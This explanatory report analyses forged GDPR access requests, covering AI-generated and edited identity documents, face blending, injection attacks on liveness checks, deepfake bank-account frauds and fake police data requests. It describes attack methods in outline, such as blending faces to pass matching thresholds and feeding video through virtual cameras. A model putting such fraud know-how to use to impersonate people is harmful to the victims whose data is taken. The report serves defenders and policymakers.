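Much of an identity document's security lies in how the state makes it. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, mentions secure paper, polycarbonate (a hard plastic), laser engraving and iridescent inks that look grainy and glittery in ordinary light. A checker can see less and less of this as the document turns into a scan, a phone photograph or an email attachment. Das, C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of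 research on document forgery, compare what each form preserves:

| What the checker has | What can reveal a forgery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | Inks that react to ultraviolet light, raised print, the material | Depends on the examiner, impossible at a distance |
| A flatbed scan | Tiny printed text, security patterns | A good scan can also serve as a forger's template |
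| A phone photograph | Sensor noise, and the ripples (moiré patterns) that appear in photographs of screens | Blur, uneven light, compression |
| A video | Movement, depth, consistency between frames | Compression |
| Data from the chip | Cryptographic proof of origin | Needs a reader, and unsuitable for many remote checks |

A controller that handles requests by email usually gets a compressed image with parts blacked out, which is worse than anything in the table.

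One test needs no special equipment. Passports and many identity cards have a machine-readable zone, the lines of capital letters, digits and chevrons at the bottom or on the back, and some of its digits are check digits. To calculate one, a checker multiplies the characters by 7, 3 and 1 in turn, adds up the results and takes the last digit of the total. For someone born on 12 August 1974, the zone gives the date as 740812, and the sum is

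7×7 + 4×3 + 0×1 + 8×7 + 1×3 + 2×1 = 122,

so the check digit is 2. A forger who changes the date and forgets the digit will fail the test. But anyone can look up the rule, so passing it proves little.

People black out the document number to protect themselves, and the zone repeats that number, so redaction removes even this test. Usually only the name, the date of birth and perhaps the photograph remain. The controller can compare these only with its own records, and the forger already needed the name, and often the date of birth, to write the request.

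Careful people also write the recipient's name across a copy. In *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking*, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO advises customers always to use KopieID, a government app that blacks out details and adds a watermark with the purpose of the copy. The watermark protects the owner if someone steals the copy from the recipient, since the next organisation will see that it was meant for somebody else. But it doesn't help the controller decide whether the image is genuine, because a forger can put the controller's name and today's date on a fabricated image, which will then look like a copy from a customer who values privacy.

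A forger with a stolen copy of an ID watermarked for another company has to remove the watermark, which is probably not difficult. Vinogradov describes a research team that used an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, to erase personal details from sample documents, and erasing a watermark is a similar task.

### What image generators can do

An image generator can produce a whole document from a description or change selected parts of an existing image, which is called *inpainting*. Inpainting is often enough for a forged request, since the forger only needs to put the victim's name and date of birth on a real card's design.

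Vinogradov tested several widely available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen, Flux and Nano-Banana, without extra training. The images looked right on the surface but did not reproduce the structure and materials that an expert would examine. Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk that generated documents could pass a forensic examination.

Das and colleagues are more worried. They write that generative tools now let people with little technical skill produce convincing documents. Their examples include a 2025 demonstration in Bengaluru of an AI model making realistic copies of two Indian identity cards, and reports that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky used AI to forge South Korean military identity cards for phishing emails. They also found that generators often spoil the lettering when editing text in non-Latin scripts, but this would not help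 a controller check a Belgian or German card.

The disagreement is mostly about who does the checking. Vinogradov's study is one expert's assessment of selected images, with no error rates, and it dates from January 2026, so newer generators may do better. Even if its conclusion still holds, few controllers employ document examiners. Vinogradov also explains that ordinary staff would probably miss a poor forgery because, while people look at faces all day and notice when one seems odd, hardly anyone has studied how a passport is printed.

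Forgers do not need an AI generator. The underground website OnlyFake sold images of passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them. Das and colleagues describe the documents as AI-generated. Vinogradov thinks it more likely that the site filled in templates based on real documents and used AI, if at all, for details such as portraits and signatures. Images from a similar service, VerifTools, contain traces of standard editing software. The method makes no difference to a controller, because either way a stranger could cheaply buy a plausible passport image.

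### Software that detects forged documents

Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards that were new to the models. They measured the *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER), the share of fakes that a detector accepts as genuine. Even the best models had an APCER above 25% at settings meant for security.

A forger can try more than once. If each new image had an independent 25% chance of passing, three attempts would give a 58% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75³). The true figure would probably be lower, because images from the same source share flaws and so the attempts are not independent.

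One reason for the poor results is the training data. Privacy concerns make it hard to publish thousands of real passports, so researchers make their own examples of "genuine" documents. According to Vinogradov, the widely used MIDV datasets contain templates that the researchers printed on laser printers and laminated. IDNet's 837,060 images are purely digital. A detector cannot learn to recognise engraved plastic or iridescent ink from examples that lack them. Another dataset, MIDV-HOLO, includes holograms, and some of its fakes have holograms drawn on with editing software, but it has only 300 videos of 20 fictitious designs.

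Das and colleagues call the difference between test conditions and real use a "Reality Gap". This gap is probably even wider for access requests, where the detector would have to work on blacked-out, compressed copies of documents from many countries.

### Genuine papers in the wrong hands

Better detectors do nothing against a document that really came from a government. Lauradoux (2022), in *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?*, describes how an authoritarian state could spy on a dissident who uses online services in the EU:

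1. The state finds out which services the dissident uses, or simply writes to many and waits to see which ones send data.
2. It issues a passport or identity card to an invented namesake with the dissident's name, date of birth and sex.
3. An accomplice, preferably in the country where the dissident lives, sends the access requests and supplies the document whenever a controller asks for it.
4. The controllers send the dissident's data to the accomplice, who passes it on.

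An app could do much of the third step. Lauradoux mentions Tapmydata, which sent people's requests for them and had contact details for 1,400 controllers. An accomplice could have uploaded the passport once and let the app send the requests.

A private person could do the same by bribing an official who issues documents. Lauradoux also warns that a state can keep a copy of a visitor's passport at the border and use it later. If the state has only a copy, the controller can ask for data from the passport's chip. This doesn't help when the state issued the passport itself, because the chip will be valid and the passport will correctly pass every authenticity check.

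Governments have legal ways to get data about their citizens, but Lauradoux argues that these are of little use against a dissident whose data is held abroad. A state that succeeded with an access request could also forge an erasure request to remove a dissident's blog, or a correction request to alter what they had published. Lauradoux did not try the attack, for ethical reasons, so there is no success rate. But the hard part is obtaining the document, and the experiments in Belgium and Rome suggest that it would be easy to persuade controllers to accept a copy.

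In Lauradoux's analysis, a document check can withstand a government only if it meets three conditions. The controller must already know who the data subject is and have a photograph or other biometric data to compare, the requester must appear in person, and the staff must know how to examine documents. Training staff is the cheapest of these to arrange. A controller without a photograph should use a second channel, such as a code sent to an email address or telephone number it had before the request arrived. Otherwise, an impostor can supply their own.

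### Remote identity proofing step by step

*Remote identity proofing* means establishing who someone is at a distance, usually from an identity document and a live image of their face. Banks use it to open accounts. Systems differ, but a typical check has four steps:

1. **Document capture.** The applicant photographs the document, often through an app that insists on using the camera. Software reads the name, date of birth and document number. Some systems ask the applicant to tilt the document so that holograms change.
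2. **Document check.** Software looks for wrong fonts, layout errors and traces of editing, or the applicant holds the document against the phone so that the app can read its chip.
3. **Selfie match.** The applicant takes a picture of their face, and software compares it with the photograph in the document.
4. **Liveness test.** The software tries to establish that a living person is in front of the camera, either by analysing the image for signs of paper, a screen or a mask, or by asking the applicant to do something such as turn their head.

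The chip is the strongest evidence of authenticity in this process. A passport chip stores the holder's details and photograph with a digital signature from the issuing state. The app checks the signature using the state's public key, and changing even one letter of the name makes it invalid. Someone could still copy everything, signature included, onto a blank chip, so many chips also hold a secret key that never leaves them. The app sends a random number, and only a chip with the right key can return the correct response. Das and colleagues warn that an attacker can relay the number to a genuine chip somewhere else. Even so, a chip check rejects all the generated images described above. EU digital identity wallets rely on similar signatures.

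The selfie match works like voiceprint comparison, but with embeddings of faces. The software has to tolerate differences in age, lighting and hairstyle, and criminals can exploit that tolerance by blending two faces into one.

A simplified calculation shows why blending works. Suppose the embeddings of two unrelated people, a and b, each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0. Their average, rescaled to length 1, is

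(a + b)/√2,

and its similarity to each of them is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the software accepts anything above 0.6 (an invented threshold), the blended face matches both people. Forgers blend pictures rather than embeddings, so real scores would differ, but a good blend can still be close enough to two people at once.

### Presentation and injection attacks

A fake can enter this process in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows it to a real camera, for example by holding up a printed card or wearing a mask. In an *injection attack*, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a fake image or video directly into the software. Injection often uses a *virtual camera*, a program that other software treats as a camera but plays whatever video the user chooses.

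| Attack | Type | Checks that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered card held up to the camera | Presentation | Security features, signs of reprinting, chip |
| Printed face, screen or mask | Presentation | Liveness test |
| Edited card image uploaded as a file | Injection | Forensic analysis, chip, refusing uploads |
| Cloned face played through a virtual camera | Injection | Virtual-camera detection, sometimes unpredictable instructions |
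| Genuine passport issued to a namesake | Neither | A face or contact address the controller already had |

A liveness test that checks for paper, screens or masks can miss an injected video, which contains none of them. Asking the person to turn their head or read out a number stops someone with a prepared recording, but software that swaps faces in real time may copy the attacker's movements onto the fake face.

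*Virtual camera detection* (2025) presents a defence that tries to establish whether video comes from a real camera. It doesn't analyse the picture, so the quality of the cloned face makes no difference. The paper treats this defence and liveness detection as complementary. An attacker could avoid virtual-camera detection by pointing a real camera at a screen that shows the cloned face, but the liveness test might then detect the screen. Virtual-camera detection is also vulnerable because it runs on a device the attacker owns and may have altered.

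Both kinds of attack target the images. Das and colleagues also list attacks on later stages, such as changing the match score or falsifying the system's reply, which require access to the system itself.

### Standards and test results

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, requires testers to report the APCER (the share of fakes wrongly accepted) separately for each kind of fake. An average would be misleading. In an invented example, a system that stops all 1,000 printed photographs and all 1,000 screens but accepts 50 of 100 masks has an average error of only 2.4%, although an attacker with a mask gets through half the time.

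Injection needs separate tests, because a system can be good at spotting masks and still be unable to verify the source of its video. In Europe, the technical specification CEN/TS 18099 covers the detection of injected biometric data. The United States revised its federal digital identity guidelines, NIST SP 800-63-4, in 2025. The guidelines now make detecting injection attacks a control objective at higher assurance levels, according to *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an article by Brightside, a company that sells security training. Neither document requires a shop or a data broker to check rights requests for injection.

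Companies that sell identity checks publish many figures. Brightside mentions a claim that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts, but warns that the sellers have a commercial reason to make the threat look large and that their methods are not comparable. This figure also counts only attempts, so it does not show how often a cloned face passes an identity check.

### Frauds with cloned faces

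In April 2024 a member of the Dutch parliament asked the finance minister about reports of criminals copying people's faces to empty their bank accounts. The minister replied, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024), that the reported incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank.

The following year a man opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names. On 17 June 2026 the Amsterdam District Court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), the news aggregator Drimble's summary of a report by the broadcaster NOS. Press reports also give the number of accounts as 46, a figure from an earlier hearing.

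DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) describes that hearing. ABN AMRO asked new customers for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. The man took some documents from social media and got others by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking applicants for copies. He then submitted them with doctored pictures of his own face, which Brightside says he had blended with each victim's photograph. He told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes and that someone else had made them while controlling his computer remotely.

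The fraud came to light when an application combined a woman's identity document with a man's selfie. Brightside says a human reviewer noticed the mismatch after the automated check had missed it. Criminals used the accounts for helpdesk fraud, in which a caller posing as bank staff persuades people to move their money. Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that the court ordered the defendant to pay the bank just over €13,000, about twice the €6,240 that prosecutors had requested.

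The case is good evidence that a blended selfie can pass an automated face match. It is weaker evidence about liveness tests, because public reports do not establish whether the man uploaded the pictures or injected them into a live check. His success rate is unknown, since nobody has published how many of his applications failed.

In Hong Kong, a syndicate also altered the documents. Police said that between September 2024 and April 2025 it blended its members' faces with the photographs on identity cards reported lost, then uploaded the altered cards with selfies. The syndicate opened bank accounts and applied for loans and credit cards. The South China Morning Post reports that the case involved more than HK$190 million and that police arrested 22 people.

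Requiring the document's chip to be read would probably have stopped the man in Amsterdam, who seems to have worked from copies. It would have been less likely to stop a group that had the lost cards themselves. The chip would have supplied the original photograph instead of the altered one, but a blended selfie might have matched that too.

An earlier Hong Kong case suggests that other checks can limit the damage. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that a group opened 54 bank accounts with identity cards stolen from at least eight people, using a face-swapping program for the facial recognition step. The group also made up to 90 loan applications to 20 banks and finance companies, but only four succeeded. Lenders may have refused the rest for reasons unrelated to the face, such as credit history.

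### Why a data request is different

When a bank opens an account for a new customer, it checks whether the applicant's face matches the identity document and, if it does, creates a record from that document. A controller that receives an access request already has a record and needs to know whether the requester is the person in it. Matching a selfie to a passport shows this only if the passport is genuine and belongs to that person.

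An online shop usually has no picture of its customers, so a forger can put their own photograph on a passport image in a customer's name and pass both the selfie match and the liveness test without cloning anyone's face. Only the document check can then catch the forgery. If the shop asks for a reading of the passport's chip instead of an image, the forger needs the customer's real passport and a face that matches its photograph.

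Banks face a similar problem when all they know about an applicant is what the applicant sends. Ma reports in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* that experts considered banks vulnerable because they relied on photographs and could not verify applicants' personal data. The experts recommended checking new customers through a government platform, which would give banks an independent source of information that a shop answering an access request rarely has.

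Some controllers, including many employers, schools and gyms, have a photograph of the data subject from before the request. Comparing faces can give them useful evidence, as long as they use that photograph and not the one in the document.

A reference on file can also be wrong. The 47 accounts at ABN AMRO were in real people's names, but the selfies were the fraudster's doctored pictures. If a victim discovered the account and asked the bank for its data, their passport would match the copy on file, but their face might not match the selfie. The contact details would presumably be the fraudster's, so if the bank replied only to the address on file, the reply would go to him instead of the victim.

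## What cloning adds to a forged request

Impostors were obtaining people's data through rights requests before cloned voices and faces became cheap to make. The reported cases show which checks real attackers got past, and none of the reports mentions a cloned voice or face.

### Reported cases

In September 2018, less than four months after the GDPR began to apply, someone broke into the Spotify account of Jean Yang, an assistant professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Yang wrote on Twitter that the intruder got her data "simply by requesting it". According to the New Statesman (2018), the data included her entire streaming history, date of birth and card details. Yang lived in the United States, but Spotify offered its download tool worldwide.

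Two years later, attackers did the same at Twitter without stealing any user's password. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that they deceived a few employees by telephone and used those employees' credentials to reach internal support tools. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 of them after resetting the passwords, and read the private messages of 36. They also downloaded the complete archives of seven accounts through "Your Twitter Data", the tool that gives users a copy of their own information. Twitter restricted the tool while it repaired its systems, including for genuine users.

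In 2023 an attacker tried passwords stolen from other websites on accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe, a technique called *credential stuffing*. The attacker reached personal information on 155,592 UK residents, according to the ICO's *23andMe fined for failing to protect UK users' genetic data* (2025). The company had no further check before customers downloaded their raw genetic data, so a password was enough to download it. 23andMe concluded that the attacker had downloaded the raw data of four customers, none of them in the UK.

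Each of these downloads was a forged access request, although the attacker clicked a button instead of writing a letter. Public examples of written requests by someone without access to the account are harder to find. Both examples from the 2022 interviews by Di Martino and colleagues came from one Belgian company with at least 30% of its national market. In one, someone repeatedly sent requests using another person's email address. The company gave no further details, so the sender could have been a criminal, a stalker or a relative trying to help. The other was an attempt by a divorced spouse. The woman who deceived the 1&1 helpline was also a former partner.

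### Fake emergency requests from the police

A related fraud, in which criminals send *emergency data requests* from hacked police or government email accounts, has a much longer public record. American police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a customer's data from a technology company. In an emergency data request, an officer supplies no court document but states that someone may be hurt or killed unless the company acts quickly.

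Krebs on Security (2022) quotes a seller who offered a government email address for $150 and suggested using it to get a girlfriend's private Snapchat pictures. BusinessWorld's *Tech giants duped into giving up clients' personal data* reports that Apple, Meta, Google, Snap, Twitter and Discord had complied with forged legal requests. Criminals used the data to harass minors and, in some cases, extort sexual images from them.

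By November 2024 one seller was charging $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Kodex, a company that screens police requests for technology firms, told the site that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it had processed in a year, about 30%, had failed a second check. Some of those may have come from real officers, and the figures cover only requests sent through Kodex. The FBI issued a warning about forged requests in November 2024, and heise online's *Targeting user data* reports similar cases in Germany.

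Jacobs, in *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, describes how the American internet provider Charter Communications took only minutes to give a customer's name, home address, telephone numbers and email address to someone posing as a Florida police officer. According to TechSpot, a member of the group responsible claimed that it had made up to 500 such requests and earned more than $18,000 in one month. The group also had a recording of a call in which a technology company's employee tried to verify a fake subpoena. The caller did not need to clone anyone's voice, since the employee had presumably never heard the real officer speak.

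These fraudsters impersonate the police instead of the data subject, so their requests are not forged rights requests. But the staff who receive them face a similar problem, because they have a legal reason to answer, little time, and an email address as the main evidence of who is asking. The cases also show that some people will pay well for one person's data.

Forged police requests may also help explain why so few forged access requests have come to light. A criminal with a hacked police account may get an answer in minutes, while a controller can take a month to answer an access request. The reporting on criminal forums describes sales of fake police requests but does not mention a trade in forged access requests. A jealous former partner without a hacked police account has fewer options and may find an access request more attractive.

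### Why few recorded cases are weak evidence

Stealing a copy of someone's data changes nothing in their account, and the controller's reply may go only to the forger. Pavur and Knerr note that the victim may never have heard of the organisation that leaked the data. They suggest that people ask companies whether anyone has already made a request in their name, but few are likely to think of that.

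Controllers also have trouble noticing abuse. The Belgian company that reported the two cases told Di Martino and colleagues that abuse is hard to identify because many requests lapse when the requester fails to supply the right proof. Those requesters could have been impostors or genuine customers who gave up. Another company had found no abuse, but it had received fewer than 15 access requests since 2018, so it would probably have found none even if impostors were fairly common elsewhere.

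The choice of interviewees further weakens the evidence. The researchers invited the 17 organisations that had withstood their 2021 test, and data protection officers at three agreed to talk. They excluded the organisations that had leaked data, for fear of biased answers, but those were the most likely to have answered a real forged request without realising it.

23andMe knew that an attacker had entered its customers' accounts but had trouble counting the stolen files. The ICO's *23andMe penalty notice* describes a bug that made the company's log record its own internal address, instead of the downloader's, for every download of raw genetic data. 23andMe therefore looked for downloads within six hours of a login from an address linked to the attacker, and counted 18 victims. The ICO thought this method could miss thefts and proposed counting every download made after the attacker had got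 into the account, which added 257 accounts. After a further review, 23andMe reduced the total to four.

An absence of public cases is only weak evidence that successful forged requests are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the victim or controller discovers 5% of successful forged requests, someone reports 20% of those, and 10% of the reports become public. Then only one successful request in 1,000 becomes public (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001). The chance of seeing no public case would be about 37% if there had been 1,000 successful requests (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and about 99% if there had been ten. Seeing none would therefore favour ten over 1,000 by a factor of less than three.

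### The argument from fallback checks

Most leaks in the experiments did not require a cloned voice or face. In *From Shield to Sword*, for example, the attackers wrote to the school that Victim A, a university professor, had attended. They mentioned the professor's graduation year, which was in a public CV, and said the request was part of a research project on the GDPR. The school did not ask for any proof that a clone could have supplied, and it sent scanned records with the names and address of the professor's parents and the family's religion.

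The checks that worked best were logins and messages to the email address on file, and a clone cannot open either. The argument that cloning nevertheless transforms the threat has four premises:

1. Many controllers hold data on people who have no account with them and whose email address they do not know.
2. Controllers that do use logins or email must still deal with people who have lost access to them.
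3. In both situations, a document, face or voice decides who gets the data.
4. An attacker can now fake all three cheaply.

If these are true, a strong check protects people only until an attacker claims to be unable to use it.

There is good evidence that many controllers have no login or email address to check. Pavur and Knerr found this among data brokers and physical shops, which mostly asked for government identity documents instead. These controllers rarely have a recording or photograph of the person either, so they have nothing to compare a cloned voice or face with. A forged document is more useful to an attacker here, and the Belgian researchers made theirs with ordinary editing software.

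The need for a fallback is also hard to dispute, because people keep their right of access when they forget a password or change their email address. 23andMe told the ICO that it had made a second login step optional partly because its customers tended to be older and less likely to have basic digital skills. The ICO rejected this as a reason for weak security and said it had seen no evidence that the company had surveyed customers or run trials. After the attack, 23andMe switched off the download tool for nearly four months, and customers could get their raw genetic data only through the fallback, which was to prove their identity to its customer care team.

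The Twitter case is the clearest example of attackers exploiting such a route. Support staff need tools to help people who cannot get into their accounts, and the attackers used those tools to reset passwords, so even a strong password gave no protection. The attackers got in by talking to employees on the phone. A cloned voice could have helped them pose as a particular colleague, though Twitter did not mention one in its description of the attack.

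It is much less clear that a document, face or voice decides the outcome of the fallback, because staff in the experiments often accepted a written excuse. Di Martino and colleagues at Hasselt persuaded five organisations in 2021 to abandon their checks on the email address, and persuaded five more to drop requirements such as a call to the customer or facts from the record. Their comparison of four experiments lists no checks that used a selfie or video call, and only 1% to 5% of organisations telephoned the customer. Some organisations asked Pavur and Knerr for a telephone interview, which they considered easy to fake but did not try.

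At least three organisations in the 2021 test looked at the victim's LinkedIn profile soon after receiving the request, which the researchers assumed was an identity check. The attackers had taken the photograph on the identity card from public sources, so if staff compared it with the profile picture, they were probably comparing two copies of the same image.

Cloning therefore makes little difference when a controller accepts excuses. It matters when the controller requires a video call or voice check instead, unless the controller sends data only to contact details it has held for a long time.

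### Each check with and without clones

Unless stated otherwise, the attacker in the table is a stranger who knows the victim's name, address and date of birth. The last column gives the evidence for the entries.

| Check | Without clones or generated documents | With them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address or date of birth | Usually passes | No change | Experiments |
| Account login | Fails without the password | Passes only if a clone persuades staff to reset the login | Experiments, but the effect of a clone is inference |
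| Code sent to the email address on file | Fails without the mailbox | Passes only if staff waive the code | Experiments, but the effect of a clone is inference |
| Facts known only to the controller and customer | Usually fails, though a former partner may pass | No change | Experiments and the 1&1 case |
| Call to the number on file | Fails without the phone | Helps someone who can answer that phone | Inference |
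| Incoming call, with staff judging the voice | May pass if nobody knows the customer's voice | More likely to pass if staff know the customer | Listening tests and inference |
| Voiceprint | Usually fails | Often passes | Laboratory tests |
| Copy of an identity document | Often passes with an edited image | Easier to produce in large numbers | Experiments and inference |
| Selfie matched with a document's photograph | Passes if the attacker's own photograph on a fake card is accepted | Can also pass with a copy of the victim's real document | Bank frauds |
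| Face matched with a photograph already on file | Usually fails | May pass if the software misses the fake video | Inference from bank frauds |
| Document's chip and a live selfie | Fails without the document | May pass with a stolen document | Inference |
| Written excuse for having lost access | Sometimes works | A matching voice or face may make it more convincing | Experiments and inference |

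Cloning matters most when a controller checks identity by voiceprint or by comparing a face with a photograph on file. Few controllers seem to use these checks for rights requests, but a bank or employer that wants something better than a scanned ID card might well choose one for people who are locked out of their accounts.

### Requests as a source of cloning material

An access request covers all the personal data a controller holds about someone, with some exceptions. That can include recordings of phone calls, CCTV images and copies of identity documents. An attacker could therefore use a forged request to get the material for a clone, then use the clone on a controller with stricter identity checks.

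Pavur and Knerr asked in their template letter for data in "backups, emails, voice recordings or other media", but they do not report receiving any recordings. A ten-minute recorded call could easily contain several minutes of the customer's speech, enough for most current cloning systems. Telephone audio is poor, but it is good enough for an attacker who plans to use the clone by telephone.

Copies of identity documents are probably more useful. One image can give the attacker a photograph, a document number, a signature and a template for the layout. A controller that keeps the copies people send to prove their identity is storing material for further forgeries, and may disclose it in reply to a later request.

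There is partial evidence that requests can yield enough information for a forgery. The attackers in *From Shield to Sword* collected all the data needed to forge a scan of a victim's national identity card, though they did not make one. The researchers expected that a convincing forged scan would let an attacker get data from many more organisations.

CCTV images are less promising because they are often blurred or taken from above, and a controller usually needs a date and place to find the right footage. Most attackers would do better with a photograph from social media.

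A voice or face is also harder for a victim to replace than a password or a bank account number. Di Martino and colleagues report a warning by Cagnazzo and colleagues that identity checks based on facts people cannot usually change, such as an account number, may no longer keep impostors out if those facts leak.

The loop would matter most for people who have little recorded speech or few photographs online. It needs at least one careless controller that holds a recording or scan of the person. No published experiment has carried out the whole loop, so it remains an inference from steps that researchers have tested separately or not at all.

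### How much difference cloning makes

A sceptic could argue that controllers can largely ignore cloning if they enforce checks that depend on possession, and will lose data anyway if they don't. In the experiments, attackers obtained data with false email addresses, edited images and excuses. In the reported cases, they used stolen passwords, deceived employees or hacked police accounts. Checks that depend on possession also held up well in practice. At the time of the 23andMe attack, 0.2% of its customers had turned on a second login step and another 21.5% signed in through Google or Apple, and the attacker got into none of those accounts.

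Most of this case rests on observation, but the sceptic has to assume that controllers still check identity as they did in 2021.

Whether cloning has a large effect depends on which controllers are left after the careless ones improve. Suppose 20 organisations hold data on a person. Four have no real check, ten reply only through contact details already on file, and six rely on a document, face or voice. If an attacker gets past 40% of those six without clones and 70% with them, the expected number of leaks rises from 6.4 to 8.2, or 28%.

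Now suppose the four careless organisations improve. Two start replying only to contact details on file, and the other two start asking for a document, face or voice. The expected number of leaks falls to 3.2 without clones and 5.6 with them, so cloning now adds 75% to the total. All these figures are invented, but they show how cloning can become more important while total leaks fall.

The leaks that cloning adds may also be more harmful than average. Banks, for example, hold sensitive data and tend to have stronger checks, some of which use faces or voices. An attacker who uses a clone to pass the fallback check at such an organisation may get data they would not have obtained with excuses.

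This case is mostly inference. Laboratory tests show that voice clones can pass verification software, and the ABN AMRO fraud shows that doctored selfies can pass a bank's check on new customers. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a cloned voice or face accompanied a forged rights request to a real organisation, so there are no measured values to compare with the 40% and 70% in the calculation.

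Cloning probably adds little at present for a stranger who writes to shops and data brokers. It probably adds most for someone close to the victim, who may already have recordings of the victim's voice, their identity documents and access to their phone. That person needs only to sound or look like the victim for a few minutes.

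## How much proof of identity the law allows

The GDPR does not allow a controller to guard against impostors by asking every requester for a passport. How much proof a controller may demand depends on whether it has "reasonable doubts" about the requester's identity and whether the demand is proportionate. The regulation defines neither term.

### Reasonable doubts

Article 12(6) lets a controller ask for more information only if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity, but Recital 64 calls for "all reasonable measures" to verify anyone who requests access. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree on how to read the GDPR, gives its view in *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), which do not bind courts. Under the guidelines, every controller should have some way to authenticate requesters, but it needs a reasonable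 doubt before it asks them for more personal data. A customer who sends a request while logged in to their account has already passed a check, so asking for an identity card as well is disproportionate.

Inside Privacy's *Guidance on how to identify data subjects* gives a German regulator's examples of reasonable doubt about identity. The requester may want a reply at contact details they have not used before, or the form or wording of the request may be unusual. The ICO's *What should we consider when responding to a request?* (2025) describes an online retailer that receives a request from a customer it has not heard from in a long time. The email address matches the retailer's records but the postal address does not, so the retailer may ask for other account details. An employer cannot insist on a utility bill from a current employee if the staff member handling the request knows the employee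 and has spoken to them about it, even if company policy requires one.

New contact details are the most useful of these signs, because nearly every successful forgery in the experiments required the controller to reply to an address it had not used before. Unusual wording is becoming less useful because many genuine requesters now use chatbots to write their letters.

### Proportionality

When a controller doubts a requester's identity, the EDPB expects it to weigh the type of data, the nature of the request, the context and the damage a wrong disclosure could do. In the ICO's example of a strict check, a doctor's practice gets a request from someone who claims to be a former patient. The name matches a record, but nothing else in the request links the sender to it. Because disclosing health records to the wrong person could do great harm, the practice may ask for a birth certificate or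 another document.

A birth certificate is poor proof of identity, because in England and Wales anyone who knows the details of a birth can order a copy, and the certificate carries a warning that it is not evidence of identity. The ICO is right that the practice should be cautious, but its example shows that asking for more burdensome proof is not always safer.

The EDPB prefers checks that use something the controller already has. An electricity company that doubts a caller can send a one-time code to the mobile number on the customer's account. An online shop can ask the customer to log in, answer a security question or enter a code from an email. It would be disproportionate for the shop to ask for an identity card, or for a bank to demand a notarised certificate from someone who visits a branch to ask about a loan.

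The EDPB considers it inappropriate to ask for a copy of an identity document unless doing so is necessary, suitable and in line with national law, which in some countries restricts copying. It points out that hotels, banks and car rental firms often ask for copies too, so many people besides the owner may have one. Controllers that handle health data or other sensitive information may still have good reason to ask, but they should record that they checked the card instead of keeping the copy.

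The EDPB also lets requesters hide the photograph, serial number and machine-readable zone. It considers the name, the date of issue or expiry and the issuing authority generally sufficient, provided that the copy is authentic and belongs to the requester. But a controller that sees only those details can hardly check whether the copy meets those two conditions, as the Rome team showed with its pixelated card. This is a good reason not to ask for the document at all. In its advice to small organisations, the ICO sees "little point insisting on photo ID" if staff do not know what the requester looks like.

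The EDPB accepts that the one-month deadline may pause while a controller waits for proof of identity, as long as the controller asked for it without undue delay. In Britain, where the month now starts only when the proof arrives, the ICO tells organisations to ask as soon as possible and to ask for more only in exceptional circumstances. Without these limits, a controller could delay an awkward request for months by questioning one document after another.

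### The risk on each side

A controller that sends a file to an impostor has a personal data breach, but demanding too much proof of identity obstructs a right that Article 12(2) obliges the controller to facilitate. Two American lawyers call this a "catch-22" in Financier Worldwide's *Subject access requests and identity verification* (2019). They recommend first checking identity against data the controller already holds, and asking for a copy of a passport only as a last resort in high-risk cases. Even then, they think it safer for the requester to show the passport in person.

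The GDPR's maximum fine for violating people's rights, for example by obstructing their requests, is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for inadequate security under Article 32 is half that, although a regulator can also fine a company for breaching the general principle of confidentiality, which carries the higher limit.

Actual fines have been far smaller, and courts have reduced fines both for weak identity checks and for obstacles to access. A German court cut the 1&1 fine for a weak telephone check by about 90%. In 2020 the Dutch regulator fined the national credit registry €830,000 for obstacles that included charging people for access, as Pinsent Masons' *Dutch regulator fines advertising company for mismanaging data handling* reports. A court later cut that to €668,000, according to lecture slides by the Leiden law professor Zwenne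 (2023).

### The DPG Media fine

The best-known case about excessive proof concerns DPG Media, a Dutch publisher that bought the magazine company Sanoma. Sanoma's customers could request or delete their data through their online accounts without further proof. Anyone who used the web form, email or post had to send a copy of an identity document before Sanoma would consider the request. Its privacy statement allowed people to black out their photograph and national identification number, but Sanoma did not mention this when it asked for the copy.

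After five complaints, the Dutch Data Protection Authority questioned Sanoma in January 2019. Three years later it fined DPG €525,000, the standard amount for this type of breach. The regulator's *Fine DPG Media for unnecessarily requesting proof of identity* (2022) says that the company asked for too much personal data and estimates that its policy of requesting proof of identity affected several hundred people. Sanoma had already switched to a verification email in December 2020, which the regulator considered appropriate. Ropes & Gray's *How to verify individuals making GDPR rights requests* (2022) counts this as the third GDPR fine over demands for identification.

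In August 2023 the Amsterdam Court upheld the finding against DPG but cancelled the fine (*ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2023:5074*). The judges reasoned that facilitating a right means putting no unnecessary obstacle in its way. In their view, checking identity is an obstacle, but the controller has a duty to do it, and nobody can draw a fixed line in advance between necessary and unnecessary checks. The controller therefore has to consider how sensitive the data are and whether a less intrusive method would work.

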